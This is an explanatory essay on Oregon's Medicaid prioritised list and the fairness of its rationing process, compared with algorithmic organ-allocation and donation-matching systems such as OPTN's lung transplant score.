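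Late in 1995, the state began charging adults in the expansion group a monthly premium of up to $28. Two thirds of households paid, and the state excused about 3 per cent, mostly because they had no income. People who still owed money after six months could not renew their coverage. The premiums raised 1.2 per cent of what the state spent on the plan, and members began to drop in and out of coverage more often. The expansion group shrank after 1995, partly because of these rules and partly because the economy was strong and some children moved to a new federal programme.

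The cuts of 2003, made during a recession, went much further. Oregon divided its members into two groups, as Perry and Hotze (2011) recount in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*. People in the traditional Medicaid categories joined OHP Plus. The adults whom the 1989 law had brought in joined OHP Standard, which had new co-payments and new or higher premiums. Enrolment among these adults fell from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000.

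Perry and Hotze write that people "were willing to do without health care" rather than share the cost, but they also note that few policymakers had realised how much a small charge matters to a family near the poverty level. "Willing" is probably the wrong word for someone with almost no income. Some people also had to decide with unclear and inconsistent information about the changes.

According to Psychiatric News, the state also ended its Medically Needy Program, which helped people whose medical bills were high relative to their income. It covered 8,750 people, 69 per cent of them adults with disabilities. The cut, which did not involve the ranking, left about 6,000 disabled adults without any of this help eleven years after HHS rejected the list as unfair to disabled people.

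By 2003, the security of a person's coverage again depended on their category, the practice Kitzhaber had set out to end. When the state could afford some new members in 2008, it drew names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000 people. The famous experiment that compared lottery winners with losers measured the effects of having insurance, not of the ranked list.

### A trade with one side fixed

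Oregon must keep its number of members times the cost of funded services per member within its budget. The 1989 law protected the number of members and the rates paid to doctors and hospitals, so if costs rose, the state could lower the cost per member only by covering fewer services. Since 2012, CMS has protected the services instead.

In an invented example, a budget of $300 million covers 100,000 members at $3,000 each. If costs rise by 5 per cent, the same services cost $3,150 per member and the state is $15 million short. Under the 1989 rule, all 100,000 people stay covered, and the state drops the lowest-ranked services until the cost per member is back to $3,000. If the funding line is fixed instead, the state can raise $15 million, pay doctors and hospitals less, or cover only 95,238 people, which leaves 4,762 without insurance so that the others can keep the lowest-ranked funded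 services.

The ban on reducing benefits still lets the state add services, but it gives a cautious legislature a reason not to, because an added service is hard to remove in a lean year. The Oregon Health Authority's *Changing how Oregon defines Medicaid benefits* (2024) records the 2012 ban without explaining it. A likely reason is the federal agency's reluctance to let members lose treatments, which was already clear in 1997.

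Oregon faced the same choice again after Congress passed H.R. 1, a 2025 budget law that cut federal Medicaid funding. According to the State of Oregon, the governor set up an advisory group to find ways to close the gap while maintaining both coverage and enrolment. A state that maintains both has to cut provider payments or administrative spending, or raise new revenue.

### Members under 21

Until 2023, Oregon's waiver let it apply the list to members under 21, although federal law otherwise entitles them to any treatment within Medicaid's scope that is medically necessary for them. In February 2022, the state decided not to request this exemption again. The Lund Report notes that the state announced the decision weeks after the publication ran an article on the subject, and that public records showed that some state and federal officials shared the advocates' concerns.

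Treatments on funded lines are still covered for young people, but since 2023 they can no longer be refused a treatment just because its line is unfunded. Someone must first consider whether the patient needs it, given their stage of development. In *OHA announces intent to modify waiver request* (2022), the Oregon Health Authority admitted that such reviews "can be lengthy and burdensome" and promised to improve them.

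The change applied to many children, since 57 per cent of those in the state depend on Medicaid, according to the legislative briefing *HB 2212*. It probably altered care for far fewer of them. In the evaluations of the 1990s, parents had reported fewer refusals for their children than adults had for themselves.

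## Was the Oregon process legitimate, and by what standard?

Few people protested once the list took effect, but people can accept an unfair process or reject a fair one. Judging whether Oregon's process deserved acceptance requires a standard, and philosophers and political scientists have proposed several.

### Fair procedure instead of agreed principles

The best-known standard is "accountability for reasonableness", from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. Its premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles for sharing out care.

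Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, describes three questions that nobody has answered with a principle most people would accept:

- How much priority should the sickest patients get when other patients would benefit more?
- When should small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few? His example is Oregon's 1990 draft, with its highly ranked dental caps.
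- Should a scarce treatment go to whoever would gain most from it, or should everyone who needs it have a chance?

To illustrate the last question, he imagines Alice and Betty, who will each die within a week without a transplant. With one, Alice would live two years and Betty twenty. Giving the transplant to Betty would produce far more years of life, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance. Another philosopher, Dan Brock, suggested a lottery in which Alice would have about one chance in ten.

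In informal polls of students and health professionals, one small minority always favoured the sickest and another always favoured the greatest total benefit. Everyone else would sacrifice some benefit for the worst off, but they differed widely over how much. Daniels expects such disagreements to last because they come from people's wider moral beliefs.

Daniels thinks that counting preferences in a vote is not enough, even though it would settle the matter. If a group can buy only one flavour of ice cream, the people who wanted vanilla have no deep complaint when chocolate wins. But someone who loses a vote about whose treatment to fund has a moral objection as well as a disappointed preference, and the majority may be wrong. The majority therefore owes the losers reasons they can recognise as relevant, even if they would have weighed those reasons differently.

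Daniels turns this into four conditions:

- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that everyone concerned can accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited money. Other versions refer to "fair-minded" people, whom *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* defines as people who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other.
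- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the other conditions hold.

Daniels and Sabin were writing about private health plans, but Daniels names Oregon's Commission as a body facing the same choices.

Some advocates of deliberative democracy go further and want the people affected by a decision to take part in making it as equals. Fleck, in *Just Health Care Rationing*, makes every citizen responsible for deciding, through informed public discussion, what counts as a fair share of care. Experts would have authority only where the public had granted it.

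Others judge a process by its results, and hold that some results are unjust however people arrived at them. HHS used this kind of standard when it objected that the list undervalued disabled people's lives. Researchers use it less often than procedural standards. Of the 16 evaluations covered in *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, 11 looked only at procedure, two only at consequences and three at both.

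### How Oregon meets the four conditions

Oregon published far more than an ordinary insurer does. Bodenheimer notes that most insurers promise to cover what is "medically necessary" and let their own medical directors interpret the phrase. Oregon's commissioners met in public and published every rank, and their minutes were detailed enough for Ankur Pandya and colleagues to study decades later. *Oregon Medicaid Priority-Setting*, a summary from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, reports that the minutes show commissioners frustrated by poor data and short deadlines, and increasingly relying on collective judgment.

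But the publicity condition covers reasons too, and the commissioners did not record most of their reasons for moving individual treatments on the list. Daniels compares published reasons to case law, because people can use them to check whether later decisions are consistent with earlier ones. Oregonians could not check the low rank of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis in this way.

That gap makes it hard to apply the relevance condition. Most of the thirteen values from the community meetings easily meet it, since nearly anyone can accept that prevention or effectiveness matters. Personal responsibility is more doubtful. Someone who regards alcoholism as a disease need not accept a patient's drinking as a reason to refuse a liver transplant. If the commissioners had given cost as their reason, the same person might have accepted it as relevant and still disagreed with the decision.

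Oregon did best on revision, because the Commission had to submit a new list every two years. OTA's reviewers had thought treatment for hepatorenal syndrome was ranked too high at line 606, and by 1995 it was at line 743 of 745. The ethicist Gerald Winslow, writing for a health policy institute at Loma Linda University (IHPL, 2023), counts such changes in response to evidence among the plan's main strengths.

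Enforcement was uneven. State law required the hearings and regular revisions, and federal officials had to approve the plan, but neither made the commissioners explain each move. Managed care plans could also make their own exceptions. CareOregon's committee approved a bone marrow transplant for one child, but the next family could not cite that decision unless the plan had published its reasons. Daniels and Sabin wanted to solve this problem.

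### What a patient could appeal

Federal Medicaid law entitles people to a hearing if the programme refuses them a service. Under current rules, a member of a care organisation first appeals to the organisation and can then ask for a state hearing before an administrative law judge.

At that hearing, an adult could argue that the doctor had entered the wrong diagnosis code, that the treatment belonged on a funded line, or that treating the unfunded condition would also help a funded one. But the patient could not win just by showing that the treatment deserved a higher rank, because only the Commission could change the list. The patient had to take that argument to the Commission, and any change might come too late.

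It makes sense to separate the two kinds of challenge, because if judges could raise a treatment's rank for one patient, people with lawyers would get care that others with the same illness did not. But separating them made appeals weakest where the list was most likely to be wrong about an individual. A patient with Schmidt's syndrome, the fatal but easily treated illness on an unfunded line of the 1991 list, would have had an excellent argument against the ranking, but a judge bound by the list could not have acted on it.

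The 1996 survey of members does not show how often patients got plans to pay for treatment the list excluded, because the 8 per cent of refusals in which plans eventually paid include refusals for breaking managed care rules. It also does not measure how much a difficult process deterred patients.

### Can a procedure be too permissive?

*If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) argues that the relevance condition rules out too little. Almost any consideration has some bearing on value for money in health care, so decision-makers end up with a long list of relevant factors and no rule for weighing them. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, balances cost-effectiveness against the severity of a disease, innovation, the needs of dying patients and several other factors.

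When those factors conflict, officials must rely on intuition. They cannot fully explain their intuitions, so habit or a vested interest can determine the outcome without anyone noticing. Oregon's thirteen unweighted values and unexplained adjustments closely fit this description.

Daniels's earlier account partly answers this. He claimed that the losing side could not call a decision unreasonable if it rested on reasons they accepted as relevant, not that a fair process would find the correct weights. A published record would also show when officials treated similar cases differently. This protects better against careless habits than against vested interests, because a lobby can push for the same thing every time and look consistent.

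Oregon's 2008 formula comes closer to what Badano wants because it states its category weights, although officials chose those weights by judgment.

Badano also objects to giving cost-effectiveness a large role, because adding up benefits across a population can require one person to bear a serious loss so that many others each gain a little. He considers the defence that a fair process, as Daniels describes it, could exclude cost-effectiveness as irrelevant. He rejects this because cost-effectiveness is plainly relevant to spending money well. He thinks the problem is that it can be unfair, which excluding irrelevant considerations would not prevent. Daniels shares some of this worry and says cost-effectiveness should inform a decision without determining it, but his conditions set no limit on how much weight it may have.

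### Taking part as equals

*Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess 2026) points out that public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy under Daniels's framework. Daniels reasons that members of the public who take part are not accountable to voters, so they cannot claim to represent anyone. They can still raise considerations that officials would miss.

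The Oregon process fell well short of the stricter democratic standard. Health workers dominated the community meetings, hardly any Medicaid recipients attended, and the participants discussed general values while the commissioners ranked the treatments.

Nagel offers a more practical test. He thinks a group of citizens given a binding decision should preferably be better than the legislature at either deliberating or representing people, and not much worse at the other. The test applies less strictly to the community meetings, which only gave advice, than to the Commission, whose list legislators could not reorder. The commissioners probably deliberated over the ranking more thoroughly than a legislature could have, but they were less representative, because the governor had appointed them and most were health professionals.

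Pandya and colleagues defend the arrangement. According to CHDS, they see Oregon's main innovation as giving these judgments to a citizen commission instead of experts or elected officials. But "citizen" is a loose description of a commission whose members are mostly professionals.

Nagel also warns that officials sometimes consult the public to pass on responsibility for a hard choice. The public can end up with the blame even if nobody intends it. In Oregon, the commissioners put contraception in a higher category than hip replacement, and the residents at the meetings did not rank treatments. Yet Hutton Ferris and Kniess write that citizens in the consultation decided to put vasectomies above hip replacements.

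### Rationing for the poor only

Most of the people who shaped the list would never be subject to it. In *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon*, Budetti (1991) called the plan "a scheme being imposed on the poor by the nonpoor". He was writing about the 1990 draft ranking, so his criticism of its data applies less to later versions, but his argument about fairness does not depend on the formula.

Budetti pointed out that politicians had decided to ration care for mothers and children on welfare, and that nobody had asked for their consent. An aide to Kitzhaber reportedly explained that the plan exempted elderly and disabled people because priorities were harder to set for chronic care. Budetti answered that the state could divide long-term care into separate services and rank those too, and concluded that the choice was political.

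The law also gave poor patients less protection if their doctors stopped treating them. A doctor who begins treatment generally may not stop because the patient cannot pay. But Senate Bill 27 protected doctors from civil, criminal and professional penalties for withholding uncovered care from patients in the plan. Budetti thought this let doctors treat poor patients in ways that would be unethical with anyone else.

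He also did not accept that the state had run out of alternatives. In 1989, Medicaid took 6.3 per cent of Oregon's state revenues, compared with a national average of 10.8 per cent. Senator Al Gore's office estimated that spending at the national average would let Oregon cover almost 140,000 more people without rationing. Actuaries had estimated that about 86,000 people under 65 and below the poverty level were uninsured.

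Those actuaries also estimated the cost of covering that group together with 94,000 existing recipients. They used an earlier trial ranking that gave services a priority from 1 to 10.

| Approach | Yearly cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full benefits, full charges, moderate management | $393 million | |
| The same, but only priorities 7 to 10 | $354 million | 10% |
| The same, but only priority 10 | $326 million | 17% |
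| Full benefits, discounted charges, aggressive management | $211 million | 46% |

Even severe rationing saved much less than lower provider payments and tighter management of care. Oregon could not fully use those alternatives because it had promised to pay providers the full cost of care. But Budetti was right that rationing alone could not pay for the expansion.

He overestimated how much care people would lose. He thought the state would need either huge new spending or a list that removed half to two thirds of services. When the plan began, treatments below the line made up only about a tenth of medical spending.

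The objection about who bears the burden does not depend on these forecasts. Opening a 1991 hearing, Senator Herb Kohl observed that people accept waiting lists for organs as long as everyone shares the risk and nobody can jump the queue (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Who Lives, Who Dies, Who Decides*, 1992). Legislators who might need an unfunded treatment themselves have a strong reason to check that it really is dispensable, but Oregon's legislators did not have that reason.

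Budetti thought rationing might make health spending more democratic if no insurer could cover what the state had dropped. Oregon's employer insurance mandate would have been a small step towards shared risk, but it never took effect.

### The care that nobody saw the poor going without

Defenders of the plan compared it with the system it replaced. Fleck tells the story of Michael, who was born in 1984 with a bowel disease that left him unable to digest food normally. His parents were uninsured teenagers, and his hospital was the only one in town that gave charity care to poor patients. After six months his care had cost the hospital $250,000. An administrator told his doctor that if Michael stayed, the hospital would have to close its emergency room to poor patients unless their lives were in danger.

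Those patients would have lost care because of a private conversation about a budget. Fleck also cites a report that uninsured poor people died of cancer at a rate 10 to 15 per cent higher than normal because they could not afford early treatment. The public never saw these deaths as the result of rationing.

Brown (1991), in *The national politics of Oregon's rationing plan*, argued that one of the great inequities in American health care lay between poor people who had insurance and poor people who did not. On this view, Oregon's critics were focusing on the wrong inequality. *Justice, Politics and Community* (1992), a defence of the plan, argued that the ethicist Arthur Caplan was wrong to assume that existing recipients would lose overall. Those recipients later gained dental care and transplants, which supports this argument.

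Perry and Hotze add that the reform moved responsibility from obscure officials to legislators, who would have to answer for the next refusal. Budetti had predicted that the list would shield politicians from blame. Both effects are plausible, because legislators voted in public on where to draw the line but could also point to a ranking that the law forbade them to change.

Perry and Hotze mention a group of scholars who preferred to let doctors ration care at the bedside because public rationing causes such bitter disputes. That might avoid those disputes, but it would leave patients with less to appeal against.

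### Where the two sides disagree

Invented figures help to separate the arguments. Each number is the share of worthwhile care that a group can get.

| Arrangement | Already on Medicaid | Uninsured poor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The list, no new money | 65 | 65 | 100 |
| The list, some new money | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Full Medicaid for all the poor, higher taxes | 90 | 90 | 100 |

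If the state adds no new money, the poor as a whole still gain because it drops the least useful services and pays for more useful ones, but people already on Medicaid lose. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will prefer this to the old system, though others may think it wrong to take services away from one group of poor people to help another while the rest of the population gives up nothing.

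Daniels made a similar comparison in *Is the Oregon Rationing Plan Fair?* (Journal of the American Medical Association, 1991). He argued that without new money, existing recipients might lose even as inequality between the poor and the rest of society fell. With new money and a sensible ranking, perhaps nobody would lose, but a different reform might reduce inequality further. The plan's fairness therefore depended partly on which alternatives were politically possible.

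Kitzhaber's supporters disagreed with Budetti, who denied that the budget had to be fixed. PNHP's *Oregon Health Benefits May be Trimmed* (2001) quotes John Santa, a state health official, as saying the issue was whether it is better "for everybody to have something than for some to have a lot". That is the right question if the budget is fixed.

The evidence on what voters would have paid for is mixed. Governor Roberts proposed a state sales tax for health care in the early 1990s, but it proved unpopular. Voters later approved a cigarette tax by a wide margin. They would probably have supported more spending than the state began with, though perhaps not enough to avoid rationing.

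The plan's early results were closer to the third row of the table than the second, which is good evidence against the charge that it took from existing recipients. The results do not resolve Budetti's complaint about consent, because people who had no real say in a decision can still object to how others made it, even if it turns out well for them.

### Popular, but with whom?

At first, the Children's Defense Fund and the American Academy of Pediatrics condemned the plan, and the health analyst Emily Friedman wrote that it denied care "only to the politically powerless poor". By 1997, Bodenheimer reported, the plan was politically popular and serious complaints about the list were hard to find. State surveys showed that 88 per cent of members were satisfied with their access to care in 1996, up from 70 per cent in 1994.

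These figures are encouraging about access, but they are weak evidence about the ranking. The survey asked members about getting care, not about how the state chose what to cover. The list was in force for most of 1994 and all of 1996, so its introduction cannot explain the rise. The survey also left out people who had lost their coverage, including those who had fallen behind on the new premiums.

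Bodenheimer attributes the fading of the protests partly to the fact that benefits had grown overall and most treatments below the funding line did little good. These were sound reasons for members to accept the rule. But he also notes that patients still got some unfunded care. The line didn't affect those patients, so their lack of protest doesn't show that they agreed with it.

Nagel argues that people are more likely to accept a policy if they believe that "people like us" had a fair hearing. To find out whether Oregon's process had earned that kind of acceptance, researchers would have to survey Medicaid recipients, especially those whose treatment fell below the funding line, and ask whether they believed people like them had been heard fairly.

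## How have automated systems been given public values, and with what results?

Since March 2023, a computer has ranked patients waiting for a lung transplant in the United States using a points formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating donated organs, chose the formula's weights after asking patients, clinicians and the public to compare its factors. It also published its polls, simulations and corrections, so its process can be compared with Oregon's. Most of the other cases here are experiments.

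### One score in place of 36 groups

The old lung allocation rules sorted patients into 36 groups, largely by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked individuals only within a group. Miller and Alcorn (2021) describe in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* how a patient 251 nautical miles away could not rank above one at 249 miles with a better blood match, even if the more distant patient was much closer to death. Oregon's 1991 categories had the same fault, since they put all heart surgery ahead of any hip replacement.

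The new formula rates each patient from 0 to 1 on every factor, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds the results:

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉.

The weights add up to 100. The last column of the table comes from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), which merged the two distance factors.

| Factor | Weight, 2023 | Weight, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
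| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor: travel cost | 5 | 15 (both distance factors) |
| Closeness to the donor: other practical benefits | 5 | |

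### Who compared the factors

In August and September 2020, 196 people completed an online exercise about lung transplants, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. They compared factors two at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much. If someone thinks survival after a transplant is twice as important as being hard to match, and being hard to match is three times as important as short travel, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Participants therefore had to say how much of one value they would give up for another. People in Oregon's telephone survey did not, because they rated one health problem at a time.

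The exercise reached the people affected no better than Oregon's meetings had. According to OPTN (2020), 64 per cent of participants worked in transplantation, medicine or research; at Oregon's meetings, 69 per cent worked in health care. Another 31 per cent were patients, a group that included relatives and donors, and 5 per cent were "general public/other". Only about ten people were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. When someone suggested a second round, staff replied that it was "more important to have informed participation than a very large sample size".

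OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee did the same exercise, and researchers estimated the weights implied by the old rules.

| | Old rules | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Patient's age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Urgency compared with survival afterwards | 67 : 33 | 75 : 25 | About 50 : 50 |

Sorting patients by distance first made distance count for 81 per cent, a weight nobody had chosen. Oregon had no such check on its ranking until OTA's audit.

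### What the committee changed

The committee then discussed the community's comparisons pair by pair, and staff asked members to explain views they didn't hold. Minutes of one meeting (OPTN, 2020) record a vote of 18 to 0 for putting children ahead of efficient placement. Members were more divided between children and patients whose bodies are hard to match, voting 10 to 3 for the children, with one member neutral. One member had asked for her late husband's heart to go to someone under 18, but no child matched and the heart went unused.

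The committee gave up its own answer on urgency and adopted the community's equal split. Simulations supported this choice, but they predicted more deaths on the waiting list than if urgency counted double. With distance weighted at 10 per cent, the predictions were 260 and 231 deaths respectively, compared with 435 under the old rules. The equal split did slightly better after surgery, with 23.4 per cent of recipients predicted to die within two years, compared with 23.7 per cent if urgency counted double. The committee judged that the equal split gave the best survival overall.

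The committee overruled the community on past organ donors, giving them a weight of 5 per cent when respondents had chosen about 12. Miller and Alcorn give the committee's reasons: past donors rarely need a lung, a higher weight would have taken points from other patients, and the urgency score should already reflect any harm from the donation. People can read these reasons and disagree with them, whereas Oregon's commissioners offered no written reasons for most of their hand adjustments.

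The same briefing contains an error, because the community weights it reports add up to more than 100 per cent. It puts the weight for hard-to-match patients at "approximately 40%", and the other weights total about 92 per cent.

### A weight of 25 that few patients collect

A weight sets the most points a factor can give. How many points patients actually get depends on the rating scale, which the committee designed. For urgency, if d is the number of days a patient is expected to live during the next year without a transplant, the 2023 formula is

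urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

The committee made the curve steep because it wanted to give the most help to people with the least time. Losing a day takes a quarter of the remaining time from someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth from someone who can wait a hundred.

The median adult on the lung transplant waiting list in 2023 could expect to live 329 of the next 365 days, according to figures in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025). That patient gets 0.39 of the 25 points for urgency, while any child gets all 20 points for age. A respondent who thought urgency deserved a quarter of the score may not have foreseen this. Committee members, however, could see the effects before they voted, using a public online tool to test different weights and scales on sample lists of patients.

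### Two patients, three versions of the score

Suppose a donor with type O blood dies, and two adults, Ana and Ben, could receive the lungs. Ana has type O blood, is 800 nautical miles from the donor, and can expect to live 230 days of the next year without a transplant. Ben has type A blood, is 40 nautical miles away, and can expect to live 300 days. Each could expect to live 1,430 of the 1,826 days in the five years after a transplant. They are alike in every other way, so the table leaves out the remaining factors. Totals may differ in the last digit because of rounding.

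| | Ana, March 2023 | Ben, March 2023 | Ana, Sept 2023 | Ben, Sept 2023 | Ana, May 2026 | Ben, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2.38 | 0.81 | 2.38 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 0.76 |
| Survival afterwards | 19.58 | 19.58 | 19.58 | 19.58 | 18.49 | 18.49 |
| Blood type | 0.46 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Closeness | 7.69 | 9.99 | 7.69 | 9.99 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 30.10 | 30.42 | 34.65 | 30.68 | 32.21 | 34.30 |

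Although neither patient's health has changed, Ben gets the first offer under the original formula, Ana under the September 2023 correction, and Ben again under the 2026 rules.

### The blood type correction

People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of any blood type can accept type O lungs. The 2023 formula was supposed to make up for this disadvantage. Blood type had a weight of 5, but the scale gave type O patients just 0.455 points. In the first three months, transplants to type O patients fell by 10 per cent, from 308 to 276, while transplants to patients of every other blood type rose.

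The simulation had predicted the opposite because, as Lyden and colleagues explain, an error let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. OPTN raised type O patients' points to 5 and did not change the weight. According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the public had two weeks to comment, and the Board approved the change on 22 September, a little over six months after the formula's launch.

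The correction raised the transplant rate for type O patients by 29 per cent after adjustment for other differences between patients, from 40 to 52 per cent of the rate that type A patients had before the change. Type O patients still had the lowest rate. Lyden and colleagues estimated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 48 fewer, with total deaths on the waiting list unchanged at about 105. By this estimate, the correction moved lungs between groups of patients without saving more lives overall, so adopting it was a value judgment as well as a repair.

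OPTN found the problem because it compared results with predictions after three months. The modellers and the committee had missed an error much like the one in Oregon's ear infection estimate. A careful public exercise could not have caught it either, because the error was not in the respondents' values.

### Taking points back for distance

The correction also increased the distance lungs travelled. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* gives a median distance of 193 nautical miles before the new system, 379 after its launch, and 417 in the first three months after the correction. In 2020, some committee members had warned that small hospitals might lack the staff and money to fly so far. One suggested starting with the old weight on distance and changing it gradually.

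In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that organisations were increasingly offering lungs to patients out of order, and that the rise coincided with the new system. On 20 November, OPTN's Board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 and reduce the other weights in proportion. It hoped that shorter distances would make the ranking easier for organisations to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment.

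The Board also replaced the distance scale, which made the change larger than the increase from 10 to 15 alone. Ben's advantage over Ana for closeness grew from 2.3 points to 8.0, more than Ana's whole advantage for type O blood.

Patients and doctors objected strongly in the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Several said the Lung Committee had opposed the change unanimously, and one cited early modelling that predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that out-of-order offers had already fallen to their earlier level. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, said a change that took almost six months to introduce was hardly an emergency. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* announced a joint campaign with an international society of heart and lung specialists. These are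 the views of people who chose to write in, but their concern has some independent support. RT Magazine, a trade publication, reports that researchers in Cleveland modelled the amendment and found that policies emphasizing distance move type O patients further down the order.

The Board may have been right that a ranking does little good if people ignore it, as many Oregon doctors ignored the funding line. But the Board changed the weight on distance without first asking the public, even though the community and the committee had both put it at about 10, roughly its value in the original policy.

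The kidney version of the score has not been used to allocate kidneys to patients. In September 2023 the Board gave the project new goals, including fewer unused kidneys and fewer out-of-order offers, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024). OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that work on the score paused in July 2025. At that time, the committee was also revising a narrower plan to place hard-to-use kidneys faster.

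### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In the lung exercise, people weighed abstract factors. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues instead asked participants to choose between patients. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with one another. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

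The researchers first asked people online which characteristics should matter. They picked three and combined them into eight patient profiles, and 289 other people then chose between the profiles two at a time. To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile i a score sᵢ such that

chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

| Profile | Share of choices won | Weight |
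|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
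| Aged 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first profile should beat the second in 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81 per cent of choices. Its predicted chances against its seven rivals average 94 per cent, which matches the share of choices it won. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until every profile's average predicted chance equals its actual share of wins.

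The computer still finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the weights only to choose among sets of that size. In simulations, which affected no real patients, those with favoured profiles were matched more often and those with disfavoured profiles less often. Most of the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

Limiting the public's values to tie-breaks is a cautious design, but the system still has to add the weights together. Suppose one swap would help the first and last patients in the table, and another would help the second and third. The totals are 1.003 and 0.339, so the system would choose the first swap. But the respondents had compared only single patients, and some might have preferred to help the second and third. Oregon had the same difficulty when it added up survey weights for combinations of problems that nobody had rated.

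The results also raise the same question HHS did in 1992, because respondents gave heavy drinkers lower priority. The researchers chose which three characteristics to include, and a real exchange would have to check whether the law allowed it to use them.

### Models that vote

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a system that modelled each person separately instead of pooling their answers. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and has volunteers drive it to organisations serving people in need. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations compared possible deliveries that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently the recipient had received food. Participants could let the computer learn a model from their choices or write their own scoring rule, then choose the one that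 represented them better.

For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system used a Borda count to combine the rankings, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it. The participants had also set each group's share of the vote, with 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipients, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. A human dispatcher saw the leading options with an explanation and made the final choice.

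When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it assigned more food to poorer areas than staff had, without noticeably longer drives. The participants had also checked their own models, whereas nobody asked Oregonians to check the thirteen values. Even so, a participant could approve a model that was wrong about cases they had never considered.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer and colleagues analysed a simpler way to combine such models, which is to average them into one. A minority then wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases, even if everyone answers honestly. If people exaggerate to gain influence and the outcome stabilises, the majority wins every dispute. These mathematical results assume two groups with uniform views, so the effect should be less extreme in real populations. They still give a reason to let models vote separately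 and to monitor which group keeps losing.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

All of these methods assume that people have fairly settled values. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking the same people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult.

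*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found changes of 6 to 20 per cent in their choices. Some participants' whole pattern of choices shifted, and simple models predicted those people less well. For another 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, who used various shortcuts, changed their minds while deciding, and sometimes wanted information the question left out. A formula that gives each characteristic a fixed weight cannot represent someone who considers patients' drinking only when their ages are close.

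These answers are more consistent than those of Ubel's economics students, who had the harder task of saying how many cures equal one life. But a 10 per cent error rate matters most in close cases, which tie-breaking rules exist to settle. By asking people twice, a designer could at least find out which weights to distrust.

### Strict order or guaranteed shares

Even with perfect weights, the form of the rule affects who goes without. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two forms. Under a strict order, the top category receives everything it needs before the next category receives anything. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed fraction of the supply. If category i has nᵢ people and weight wᵢ, and there are B places, each person's chance under weighted shares is

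Pᵢ = min(1, wᵢB / (nᵢ × Σw)).

The lung score is a strict order even though it uses weights, because the weights are used to rank patients and lungs are then offered from the top of the ranking. Oregon's list was also a strict order, but of treatments.

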